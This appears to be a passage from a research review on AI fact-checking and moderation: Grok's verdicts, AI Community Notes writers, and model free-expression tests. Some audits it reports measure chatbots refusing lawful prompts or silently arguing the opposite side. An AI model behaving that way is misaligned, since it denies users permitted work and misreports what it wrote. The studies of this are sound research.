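An overall agreement rate cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could find out by asking fact-checkers for a probability as well as a verdict, then letting them see one another's sources. If two fact-checkers give similar probabilities but different verdicts, they are using the scale differently. If they agree after sharing sources, one of them had probably missed something. If they still disagree after both steps, that is a reasonable sign that the claim is contested.

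A model can give conflicting answers to the same factual question. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users repeatedly asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of Grok's early replies wrongly said the video showed Tel Aviv's airport. The replies became more accurate after a Community Note appeared and Grok began citing it.

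Disagreement looks worse when more models are compared, because all of them must give the same verdict to count as agreeing. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, asked five leading models to judge 1,000 user-submitted claims, and they were not unanimous on 63% of them. Even if each model were independently right 82% of the time, all five would be right together on only about 37% of claims.

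Agreement between fact-checks on X can also mislead, because they may rest on a single piece of evidence. Grok cited a Community Note about the airport video, and some people who write notes cite Grok.

### The missing "true" verdicts

*Fact-check?* examines what users asked Grok in January and February 2026 and what Community Notes did with the same posts. From a 10% random sample of requests, the researchers kept 36,675 that concerned 29,294 posts which were still online and were not themselves replies. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted Grok's answers into four categories:

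- **True:** Grok affirmed the claim, fully or with minor caveats.
- **False:** Grok rejected the claim, fully or mostly.
- **Unclear:** Grok gave a mixed, partial or non-committal answer.
- **Refused or hedged:** Grok declined, said it could not verify the claim, or answered something else.

Of the 24,439 posts for which the researchers recovered an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false. It gave unclear answers on 20.0% and refused or hedged on 2.1%. People who doubt a post enough to ask about it therefore seem to doubt true claims about as often as false ones. This inference relies on Grok's own verdicts, and only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. The researchers had Perplexity check a sample. Excluding posts it could not resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

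Grok's "unclear" category contains partly true claims as well as contested ones. Perplexity could not resolve 15% of the posts in that category, compared with about 11% of those that Grok had called true or false. The real difference may be larger, because Perplexity's instructions discouraged it from leaving a question open. Even so, a vague answer from Grok is a poor sign that the evidence is divided.

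To check the coding, two people also sorted 100 of Grok's replies into the four categories, judging only what Grok had meant and not whether it was right. They agreed on 84% of the replies, but on 99% of those that both had called either true or false. Most of their disagreements were over whether a reply was firm or mixed.

Community Notes contributors wrote no note on 84.4% of the same posts, and only 3.3% had a note on display when the researchers checked. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post was not misleading, but X's code never displays notes of that kind. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes saying that a post was misleading (60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0%).

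This rule matters for claims that people wrongly doubt. A woman who posted in September 2021 that her period had changed after vaccination could have received a note disputing her account, but under the current rule no note supporting it could appear. A post without a note may be true, unresolved, or false but unchecked, and readers cannot tell which.

Community Notes displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Another Claude model, whose coding no person checked, classified 57.3% of them as calling the central claim false. It classified ten (5.8%) as objecting that the claim had been accurate when posted but was now out of date. It is useful to tell readers about such a change, but unfair to the poster to call the original post misleading.

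### Early answers and late notes

Grok usually answers long before a note appears, but few people see its answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 in *Asking Grok*. Users asked it to verify something in only 17.8% of the requests. The rest ranged from general questions to jokes. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, and the median reply had 44 views.

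The exchanges concerned 69,157 posts, of which 4.9% received at least one proposed note. Raters found 18.8% of those notes helpful, and the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. In 85.7% of the cases where a helpful note appeared, someone had already asked Grok about the post.

A single Grok reply that reaches 44 people prevents little harm if it is correct, and does little damage if it is wrong unless someone spreads a screenshot. A displayed note reaches far more people, so it should meet a higher standard of evidence, and more evidence is usually available by the time it appears. If the post is dangerous, the delay does harm, because most readers may see the post before the note does appear.

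Grok could also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a study that Indicator reported on in January 2026, Zhou and Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether it later received a helpful note. The two results are compatible, since Grok could reduce interest in the whole programme without affecting which posts get notes. Comparing activity with an earlier trend cannot rule out other causes.

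### How AI note writers work

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the design, in which both people and models write notes but only people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, describe the system that followed in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok. A new writer must first submit 50 trial notes, and X checks that nearly all the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that they address the post's claim without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes it may publish depends on its record:

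hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can write 50 notes a day. A rate of 20% allows 500. Notes that too few people have rated do not count against the writer, but a note that many people rated without agreeing lowers the writer's allowance, even if the note is accurate.

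X's own AI writer is by far the most productive. One of its models predicts which posts will get a helpful note and discards about 83% of the posts on the longest list. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and draft notes, and other models reject the weaker drafts. Another model may delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail. In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, and it took up 22% of the raters' effort.

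Saving volunteers' time is a sensible goal, but every stage is designed to produce a note that people will approve, which is not the same as a true one. This could steer the system away from divisive claims, including refuted ones that many people still believe. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the topics of the posts it discards and keeps.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the programme's first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. It found that X displayed AI notes about twice as often as human ones. Li and Bakker (2026) found the opposite in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built a single AI writer, which published 1,614 notes, and compared these with notes that people had written on the same posts.

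| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all posts (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, political notes (R Street Institute) | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Helpful, among notes with a final rating (R Street Institute) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Displayed, same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute's comparison may partly reflect which posts each group chose. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI notes usually arrived later because users had to flag a post before the AI could write about it, so the AI notes collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score.

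The 88.8% figure is of little use for judging how AI notes perform on contested claims, because it leaves out notes that X's polarisation filter blocked for drawing support mostly from one political side. Notes on contested or partisan claims are especially likely to be blocked this way. Li and Bakker also found that the AI's advantage depended on the rater's politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the centre and on the left scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher.

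Both studies found that raters were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. The AI writers sometimes corrected jokes or details irrelevant to a post's point. X gives AI writers no way to say that a post is not misleading, so when they find nothing wrong, they can only submit no note.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, identified eight AI accounts that were then writing 5–10% of the notes displayed each day. Human raters catch many mistakes. For example, an AI wrote that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently because it had no information about his second term, and raters kept the note from appearing.

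A rejected draft can still spread a false claim. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that television footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The footage was new, and raters never approved the note. But contributors can see drafts, and a screenshot of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz then repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

### The Los Angeles vote-count rumour

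Raters can also block accurate notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traces the rumour to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results. The feed updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

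As in Antrim County in 2020, people had seen a real oddity and given it a false explanation. The county's records refuted the rumour. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed them and said every candidate had received votes in every update.

DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour and eight defended it. AI accounts wrote 13 of the notes. X had displayed none of the 60 by 10 June, although most had plenty of ratings.

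X's own tools made mistakes early on. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the platform's collaborative notes, which a model drafts and then revises as people rate them and suggest changes. The model's first draft on the rumour confirmed that results had shown a batch with no votes for Pratt. It had checked that the screenshot was genuine but not whether the claim was true, and it later corrected the note. Grok at first called the result anomalous but added that the data might be incomplete. That caveat was fair when there was little evidence, and Grok rejected the rumour once corrections were available.

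DiResta concludes that when one political side badly wants to believe a claim, its raters can in effect veto a correction. That is plausible, but a count of stalled notes does not show why people rejected them. Some raters may have accepted the correction but disliked its wording or thought a note unnecessary. For the posts that *Fact-check?* examined, raters said that the post needed no note in 54.3% of "not helpful" ratings on notes calling a post misleading. In 29.4% of those ratings, they said that the note was incorrect. Counting the same reasons for the Los Angeles notes would show how many raters disputed the vote totals.

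The raters' disagreement did not make the claim contested, because no competent body that had examined the records disputed the totals. Raters might be just as divided over a note about the pandemic's origin, where the evidence is unsettled, and X would again not show the note. A model that learned only from which notes succeed could not distinguish the two cases. A model should judge a claim like the one about Pratt from the county's records, and use the raters' objections to improve the note's wording.

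## Whether models trade free expression against harm as people do

People who agree that a post is false may still disagree about what a platform should do with it. On X, for example, many raters reject even accurate Community Notes because they think the posts don't need them. A model that moderates posts also has to decide how much harm justifies interfering with speech. One way to judge its decisions is to compare them with what the public wants.

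### What people say they would remove

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators. They read about invented accounts that had posted misinformation about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The study was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the researchers varied several features of each case at random to measure how much each one affected people's decisions. The features were the topic, the person behind the account, their party, their number of followers, the severity of the post's consequences, and whether the account had posted misinformation before.

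Max Planck Society's *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation* reports that, on average, 66% of respondents would have removed the post. The share was 71% for Holocaust denial, 69% for election denial, 66% for anti-vaccination posts and 58% for climate change denial. Respondents chose to penalise the account more often, with 33% choosing a warning and 45% a suspension. At least 12% of their decisions therefore penalised the account but left the post up.

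The topic, the severity of the consequences and whether it was a repeat offence had the largest effects on respondents' decisions. The account's party and number of followers had little or no effect, and respondents were no harsher towards accounts from the other party. But Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to remove posts or penalise accounts on all four topics. Part of this gap may come from disagreement about facts, since someone who believes fraud decided the 2020 election has a reason to leave up a post that says so. But the gap also appeared for Holocaust denial, where factual disagreement is a much less plausible explanation, so some of it probably reflects differences in how much people value free speech. *Illusory interparty disagreement*, a similar experiment on hate speech with 3,357 Americans, found that supporters of the two parties agreed on what to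 remove but didn't realise that they agreed.

Kozyreva and colleagues presented the posts to respondents as misinformation and told them what harm had followed. Respondents who left a post up were therefore tolerating a known falsehood and a known harm to protect speech. The threshold formula omits the value of protecting speech because it includes no downside to acting against a false claim. Since every post was presented as false, the survey cannot show what people want done with claims that are still unresolved. Someone who would remove a vaccine falsehood that had led to deaths might well leave up a post about a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

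In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) let people decide for themselves what was misleading. They gave 368 news articles to 500 American online workers and collected equal numbers of ratings from liberals, conservatives and everyone else. Before rating an article, workers had to search for other coverage and link to it. They then scored how misleading the article was and how harmful it would be for people to be misinformed about its topic, and said whether platforms should inform readers that it was misleading, reduce its distribution or remove it.

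Workers wanted a label in 34% of ratings, reduced distribution in 27% and removal in 12%. Wherever a majority wanted reduced distribution, a majority also wanted a label. The 12% cannot be compared with the 66% in the other survey, because many of the articles the workers rated were sound. Four journalists checked the articles, and about half received an average score below 3 on a seven-point scale of how misleading they were.

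The workers often disagreed. On 146 of the 368 articles, between 30% and 70% of the workers wanted a label, and only one article had more than 70% support for removal. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on similar numbers of articles, but each group wanted more action against the other side's sources. The two groups' preferences had a correlation above 0.9 for sources without a known bias, but only 0.55 for removing articles from liberal sources.

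This partisan pattern did not appear when Kozyreva and colleagues varied the party of the account. The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that politics influences people more when they must judge for themselves whether something is false. If so, public preferences would be least reliable for contested claims.

Public demand for a label is poor evidence that a claim is false, because people also want labels on some true claims. One article in the study correctly reported, with some added political commentary, that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had consulted a copy of the Constitution when asked about the 14th Amendment. It scored only 3.5 out of 7 for being misleading, but 77% of workers wanted it labelled. Almost the same share, 78%, wanted a label on a satirical story that scored 6 and contained an invented quotation from Bill Clinton.

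Preferences also vary by country. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries about hate speech, not misinformation. They showed everyone a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals", adapted from an example in X's own rules. The post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, chosen at random. Respondents could choose to leave the post alone, add a warning label, reduce its reach, remove it or suspend the account.

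The target of the attack made very little difference. Support for intervening was widespread, but much weaker in the United States than in France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country, people who put protection from harm ahead of free speech were more likely to choose removal or suspension. In most countries, people on the right were less likely to choose them than people on the left. A model that matched American preferences might therefore seem too lenient in Brazil, so a developer who wants a model to decide as people do has to specify whose preferences it should match.

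### Giving models the same cases

No published study appears to have given language models the cases that Kozyreva and colleagues gave people. Researchers could easily give a model the same descriptions, ask for the same two decisions and measure how much each feature changed them. If, for example, people removed 56% of posts with mild consequences and 76% of posts with severe ones, while a model removed 66% of both, the average removal rates would match even though only the people were responding to the severity of harm.

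Even matching the average is hard, because a model tends to give the same answer each time it sees the same case. If 66% of people would remove a particular post, a model that follows the majority will remove it every time. Doing this in every case could remove nearly all the posts in the survey, although people chose to leave them up a third of the time. Researchers would have to decide whether a good model should follow the majority or reflect how divided people are, for example by adding a label where opinion is close.

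To study contested claims, researchers would also need to vary the claim's status, for example by pairing the same post with evidence that refutes its claim, supports it or leaves it open. A model could closely match Americans' judgments on refuted claims yet remove open claims just as often as refuted ones, a serious fault that would not show up in the original cases. Researchers should also ask separately for the probability that the claim is false, as Yamin and colleagues did. They should write new cases, since the models' training data may include descriptions of the published ones.

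The closest work is on hate speech. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models' decisions were close to people's, though biases remained.

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, used the same human experiment to compare the effort of people and models. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy modelled on X's. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, so the slur gave no reason to choose either one, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. For single decisions, the correlation between human time and the length of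 model reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. When both measures were averaged over each combination of slurs, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.93.

Davidson suggests that platforms could send human reviewers the posts that models reason about longest. This might also help to find contested claims, but a model could reason for longer because the evidence is divided, because two values conflict or because the post is confusing. The task made everyone choose one of two posts, so it cannot measure how willing people or models are to leave both up, which is the decision that matters most for free expression.

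### What chatbots will and will not write

Most tests of free expression in language models measure what the models will write for a user. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects including elections and misinformation. The models refused less often than in a similar exercise in 2024. Those from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, and Alibaba's was the most restrictive. All except DeepSeek's were more willing to set out an argument in the abstract than to write a social media post.

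In a companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) took 50 headlines from American news sites in June 2025 and had models turn them into 264 opinion questions, such as whether a university would infringe academic freedom by suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza. They then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to every question, first as a direct answer and then as a social media post.

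The models never refused. Their direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but some of their posts argued for the opposite side.

| Model | Argued "no" when asked for a "yes" post | Argued "yes" when asked for a "no" post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |

The small differences mean little because GPT-4o classified the posts, and human coders found it was right only 89% of the time. The results for particular topics are also uncertain, since some topics had only five questions. When asked to argue "no" on free speech questions, GPT-4o argued the opposite side in four of five cases, mostly by defending free speech. DeepSeek did the same on half of the 34 such requests about violence and harm, often when the post was supposed to argue against putting safety first. Models therefore defended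 free speech in some posts and safety in others, but the questions did not set the two values against each other, so the test cannot show which one a model would put first.

Switching sides is sometimes reasonable too. All four models did it on some posts about Jeffrey Epstein, for example when asked to play down the need for evidence that political leaders were on his supposed list. Greene and Shapiro count this as a restriction on expression, and in a sense it is, but it also guards against accusing people without evidence. Their stronger complaint is that the models did not tell users about the change, so a user who skims the post may publish the opposite of what they meant.

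None of this work tests moderation, and a model's willingness to write a claim may not predict whether it would remove a post making that claim. A model might leave up a post that it would refuse to write, as a newspaper editor may print a letter that she would never write herself. A model that writes anything its user requests could also remove many posts when given a strict policy prompt. To learn how the two behaviors are related, researchers would have to give the same model both tasks on the same claims.

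### Whether the values lie in the model or in its instructions

Suppose two models moderate the same posts under two policy prompts, one stressing open debate and the other stressing harm prevention. If both models remove about 30% of posts under the first prompt and 70% under the second, the balance between free expression and harm depends mostly on the instructions. If one model removes about 30% under either prompt and the other about 70%, it depends mostly on the model. No published study seems to have made this comparison with contested claims, but several have tested parts of the question on other material.

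In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models adopt different political viewpoints. The models answered a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented people. The questionnaire placed each persona from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. For each model, the researchers picked 400 personas with extreme results, then asked the model to identify hate speech while playing each one.

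Llama 3.1 70B was about as accurate when it played authoritarian right-wingers (78.9%) as when it played libertarian left-wingers (77.9%). But it flagged 31.5% of the texts in the first role and 36.7% in the second, a difference that a company checking only accuracy would have missed. When it played left-wingers, it caught more of the hateful texts (83.5% against 73.8%), and the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (about 24% against 20%).

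Changing the model mattered about as much. When both played authoritarian left-wingers, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 34.7% of the texts and Qwen2.5-32B flagged 28.2%.

The effect was larger on 688 hateful posts about political groups. In left-wing roles, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of the posts attacking liberals and 55.5% of those attacking Republicans. In right-wing roles, it flagged 51.0% and 68.0%, respectively. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts in left-wing roles, whichever group they attacked. Kozyreva and colleagues found no comparable favouritism in people, but they varied the post author's party rather than the group attacked.

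The personas were deliberately extreme, and a company is unlikely to give its moderator such a persona. But a milder slant could easily get into a policy prompt by accident, for instance if all its examples of election misinformation came from one party. The study's political test included only hateful posts, so it cannot show whether personas changed how many harmless political posts the models flagged.

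A model's decisions can also change when its instructions stay the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as abortion and policing, and counted the refusals. They ran this test every two weeks from the summer of 2025 with the same version of each page, so any change had to come from the model, the software around it or chance.

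Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Without an announcement, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues note that both changes coincided with news events, but offer this as a lead for further research.

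Repeating an encyclopedia is a different task from moderating users' posts, and some refusals were unrelated to the subject. In the first run, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as its reason in 103 of 166 refusals. The audit is still a good reason for a platform to keep a fixed set of test posts and rerun them whenever its supplier updates the model. Otherwise, the platform might not notice a change in how the model treats vaccine posts.

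Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) ran the most direct test of instructions to models in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, texts from four moderation datasets and asked separately whether each text broke each of three rules. The rules covered offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and instructions that a reader could follow to do harm. Asking how to kill someone and get away with it breaks the rule on intention but not the rule on instructions, because the question doesn't contain any instructions. Llama 3.1 70B flagged the question under both rules.

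The models often gave the same verdict when the rules required different ones. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right 99% of the time when the rules on intention and instructions agreed, but 29% of the time when they conflicted. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. On a set of conversations between users and chatbots, the figures were 59% and 17%.

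GPT-5.2 could tell some rules apart. On the online comments, it got both verdicts right 74% of the time when the rules on wording and intention conflicted, but only 46% of the time when they agreed. All the models tended to flag mild or joking language under the rule on wording.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the "correct" verdicts. When five people judged a sample of 200 texts, their majority view matched those verdicts 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. But any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time on wording and intention, so neither rule has a very clear boundary. These problems can't explain the whole gap between 99% and 29%.

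Researchers could run the same test on misinformation, with one rule against false claims and another against claims likely to cause physical harm. A post saying that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon breaks only the first rule. An accurate post about myocarditis that discourages young men from vaccination might break only the second. A model that flagged both posts under both rules would be labelling posts as generally bad rather than applying the rule in its prompt.

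Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to a model's instructions had some effect. Neumann and colleagues argue that such instructions still give people far less than full control over the model. They report no experiment, but they describe how a policy changes when people rewrite it for a machine. Specialists and moderators normally work out what a rule means by discussing difficult cases, and a prompt condenses those discussions into one text. Volunteers who run their own communities may reword their rules until the model applies them properly, so the rules gradually change to suit what the model can handle. Some may also keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, which prevents members from reading the rules that govern them.

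Neumann and colleagues point out that a model learns from past language, while a community's norms keep changing. The problem is worse for contested claims because the evidence changes too. The researchers recommend testing how much the wording of a prompt changes a model's decisions, but say that even good test results could not guarantee fair moderation.

How a model weighs free expression against harm seems to depend partly on the model and partly on its instructions, and nobody has measured how much each contributes when it labels misinformation. A platform is responsible for the model's decisions because it chose the model and wrote the prompt. It also cannot cite a well-written prompt as proof of how the model behaves.

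### What would make a decision a good one

Agreement with the public is only one possible standard for moderation. One argument for it is that platforms set rules for how very large numbers of people talk to one another, and those people have a claim to be heard about the rules. Jason Reifler, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey, told the Max Planck Society that ignoring public support for action against misinformation could undermine trust in moderation policies, though he added that public preferences are not the only benchmark.

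The main problem with following the majority is that free speech exists largely to protect people whom the majority would silence. In March 2020, a majority that trusted the World Health Organization might have voted to remove posts saying that COVID-19 was airborne. People's survey answers depend on what they believe, and many may be wrong about a contested claim. Sometimes there is also no clear majority, as with many of the articles that Atreja and colleagues studied.

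International human rights law offers a standard that does not depend on popular opinion. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only through a clear law and for a legitimate aim, such as public health or the rights of others. The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate, so a state should not use a severe measure where a milder one would work. The treaty binds governments, not companies, but Meta's Oversight Board applies the same test to Meta's decisions. Facebook's 2021 ban on calling the coronavirus man-made would probably have failed it, since milder measures were available.

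Critics can fairly object that the test gives moderators questions to ask but doesn't specify how much harm outweighs how much speech. Democracies that accept the same broad principles reach opposite answers. Theocharis and colleagues explain that Germany's emphasis on human dignity helps to justify its ban on Holocaust denial, while American law broadly protects even false or offensive speech. A model told to act "proportionately" would most likely get the balance from its training.

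Broad legal duties can also undermine the freedom they are meant to protect. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act lists very general risks, such as negative effects on civic discourse, and that a political body often oversees enforcement. It adds that moderation algorithms can give conflicting predictions. If a model removes one post but leaves up another that makes the same claim, the removal is hard to defend as necessary.

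A third approach is to judge how a platform makes its decisions. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about hard cases, so a platform should publish its rules, give reasons for each decision and let users appeal to someone who can reverse it. Neumann and colleagues take this view, and add that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. Atreja and colleagues make a related point that juries help make an outcome acceptable by giving a definite verdict. For example, a jury that is 70% sure cannot award 70% of the damages. A misinformation label is also definite, but a platform can say how sure it was.

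The most serious objection is that a fair procedure can still produce a wrong label. If the appeal panel relies on the same mistaken health agency as the model, it will confirm the mistake. Appeals are also slow, and a post may have lost most of its potential audience by the time its author wins. If the platform has only demoted the post, the author may not know there is anything to appeal. Davidson also warns that a model's written reasoning may hide what drove its decision, in which case the post's author would be contesting the wrong reasons.

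For contested claims, the human rights test should probably come first, because it can rule out removal even when most people want it. Public preferences could then help a platform choose among the remaining measures, such as adding a note or slowing distribution. Appeals would work best if reviewers could reconsider the evidence as well as how the rule was applied. An Israeli doctor whose post about myocarditis lost its reach in May 2021 would have needed a reviewer willing to examine the new cases, not just whether the post contradicted the CDC.

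## Comparing models with past platform decisions

In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped in May. A current model would probably leave most such posts up, perhaps with a note about the lack of evidence. This would not show that the model has better judgement than Facebook's staff had, because its training text probably contains information they did not have in February 2021, including the scientists' letter in *Science*, the intelligence reports, Facebook's own change of policy and years of articles criticising the ban.

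Hindsight leakage occurs when knowledge of later events affects a model's judgement even though researchers have told it to judge from an earlier date. It can happen while a dispute is still unresolved. The origin of the COVID-19 virus is still unknown, but a current model has learned that many scientists came to take the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously, which a moderator in February 2021 could not have known. Leakage can also make a model look too strict. If it labels a March 2020 post about hydroxychloroquine false, it may be relying on trials that were unfinished at the time.

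### How to run a dated test

A fairer comparison is a dated test, in which the model judges a claim using only the rules and evidence available on a stated date. Researchers could run one as follows:

1. Choose claims by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, take every claim on Facebook's list of 8 February 2021 and a random sample of the health claims that users reported that week. Check that the sample includes claims that stayed false and claims that were true all along.
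2. Fix a date for each claim, and add later dates if the evidence or the rules changed.
3. Compile a file of the studies, official statements and news reports that a moderator could have found on that date, along with the platform's rules.
4. Ask several experts to record the claim's status from the file alone and to cite the documents they relied on.
5. Give the model the evidence and ask how likely the claim is to be false, without mentioning moderation.
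6. In a fresh conversation, give it the evidence, the post and the platform's rules, and ask what should happen to the post.
7. Repeat the sixth step with other policy prompts.

The experts and whoever compiles the file have hindsight too. Requiring citations helps, because an expert who calls a claim "open" must then cite a document from the time that left it open. But the compiler can still include an obscure paper that only later became famous.

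Steps 5 and 6 are separate because Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning the consequences of a mistake can change a model's stated probability. Step 7 shows how much of any difference between the model and the platform comes from the rules. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains a useful pair of prompts for medical posts. Under the permissive prompt, the model should remove only claims that contradict established scientific consensus. Under the strict one, it should remove anything without clear mainstream support, and the prompt adds "When in doubt, remove." Only unproven and partly true claims should be treated differently under the two prompts, because both should lead the model to remove false claims and leave true ones up. If a model removes the same posts under both, it is not following the prompt on the contested claims.

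### How to score it

To judge the model's probabilities on claims that later evidence settled, researchers can use the Brier score, as Rahman and colleagues did for their human judges. For one claim it is

(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability that the claim is false, and y is 1 if it proved false and 0 if it proved true. A model that gave 0.9 to a claim that proved false would score 0.01, and one that gave 0.3 would score 0.49. A useful model should average below 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

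Researchers cannot calculate a Brier score for claims that are still open, because those claims have no outcome yet. They can judge how the model handled an open claim by comparing its action with the claim's status at the time. For settled claims, they should also compare the action with the later status, because the two comparisons can give different results.

| Claim and date | Status then | Status later | A "false" label on that date |
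|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism, February 2021 | Refuted | Refuted | Right by both standards |
| Hydroxychloroquine helps against COVID-19, March 2020 | Open | Refuted | Needless then, but matches the later evidence |
| COVID-19 is airborne, March 2020 | Open | Supported | Wrong by both standards |

It is fairer to judge a moderator by a claim's status at the time of the decision, because the moderator could not have known how it would change. The later status is more useful for estimating how much good or harm the label did.

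A comparison should count needless labels and missed falsehoods separately, because two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes, as the suspicious and lenient models did. In a dated test, a "false" label is needless if the evidence available at the time had not refuted the claim, even if later evidence did.

### A hypothetical example

The following test is hypothetical, and its probabilities are invented. Researchers test a model on a user's post, "The virus was natural and escaped from a Wuhan lab by accident," using files from three dates.

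The file for 10 February 2021 includes Facebook's new ban on calling the virus man-made and the previous day's statement by the WHO's team in Wuhan that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely. The file for 27 May 2021 adds the letter in *Science* and the end of the ban. The file for 1 December 2026 adds the divided intelligence assessments and the WHO advisory group's report. The experts record the claim as open on all three dates.

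| Date | Probability that the claim is false | Prompt A: label only refuted claims | Prompt B: label claims that health authorities consider very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2021 | 0.80 | Context note | "False" label |
| 27 May 2021 | 0.65 | Context note | Context note |
| 1 December 2026 | 0.55 | Context note | Context note |

The "false" label in February was needless because the claim was still unresolved. But the model gave the same probability under both prompts, so the error came from prompt B. Facebook's rule did not cover the post as written, because its author says the virus was natural. If the model removed the post when given Facebook's wording, it would have misread the rule.

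Nobody can calculate a Brier score until the pandemic's origin is known. The February probability would score 0.04 if investigators found the infected animal that started the pandemic and 0.64 if they found records proving an accident, but the February label would be unnecessary in either case.

The fall from 0.80 to 0.55 could be a reasonable response to the changing evidence. A constant 0.55 on all three dates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have judged the three files equally inconclusive or might have relied on its training data instead of the files. Researchers could test this by adding an invented report to the February file saying that the Wuhan laboratory had held a nearly identical virus. If the model were using the file, its probability should fall sharply.

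### Whether models can ignore what came later

The simplest way to limit hindsight is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this instruction on three models. It worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions of fact, such as who was president in a given year, and 70.0% of the time on words whose meaning had changed. It worked only 19.2% of the time when the question didn't mention the later event but the event had affected the answer. For example, a model told to use only what people knew in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, as planned, not in 2021. Moderation is closer to the Olympics question, because a model could avoid mentioning anything after February 2021 and still let later events influence its answer.

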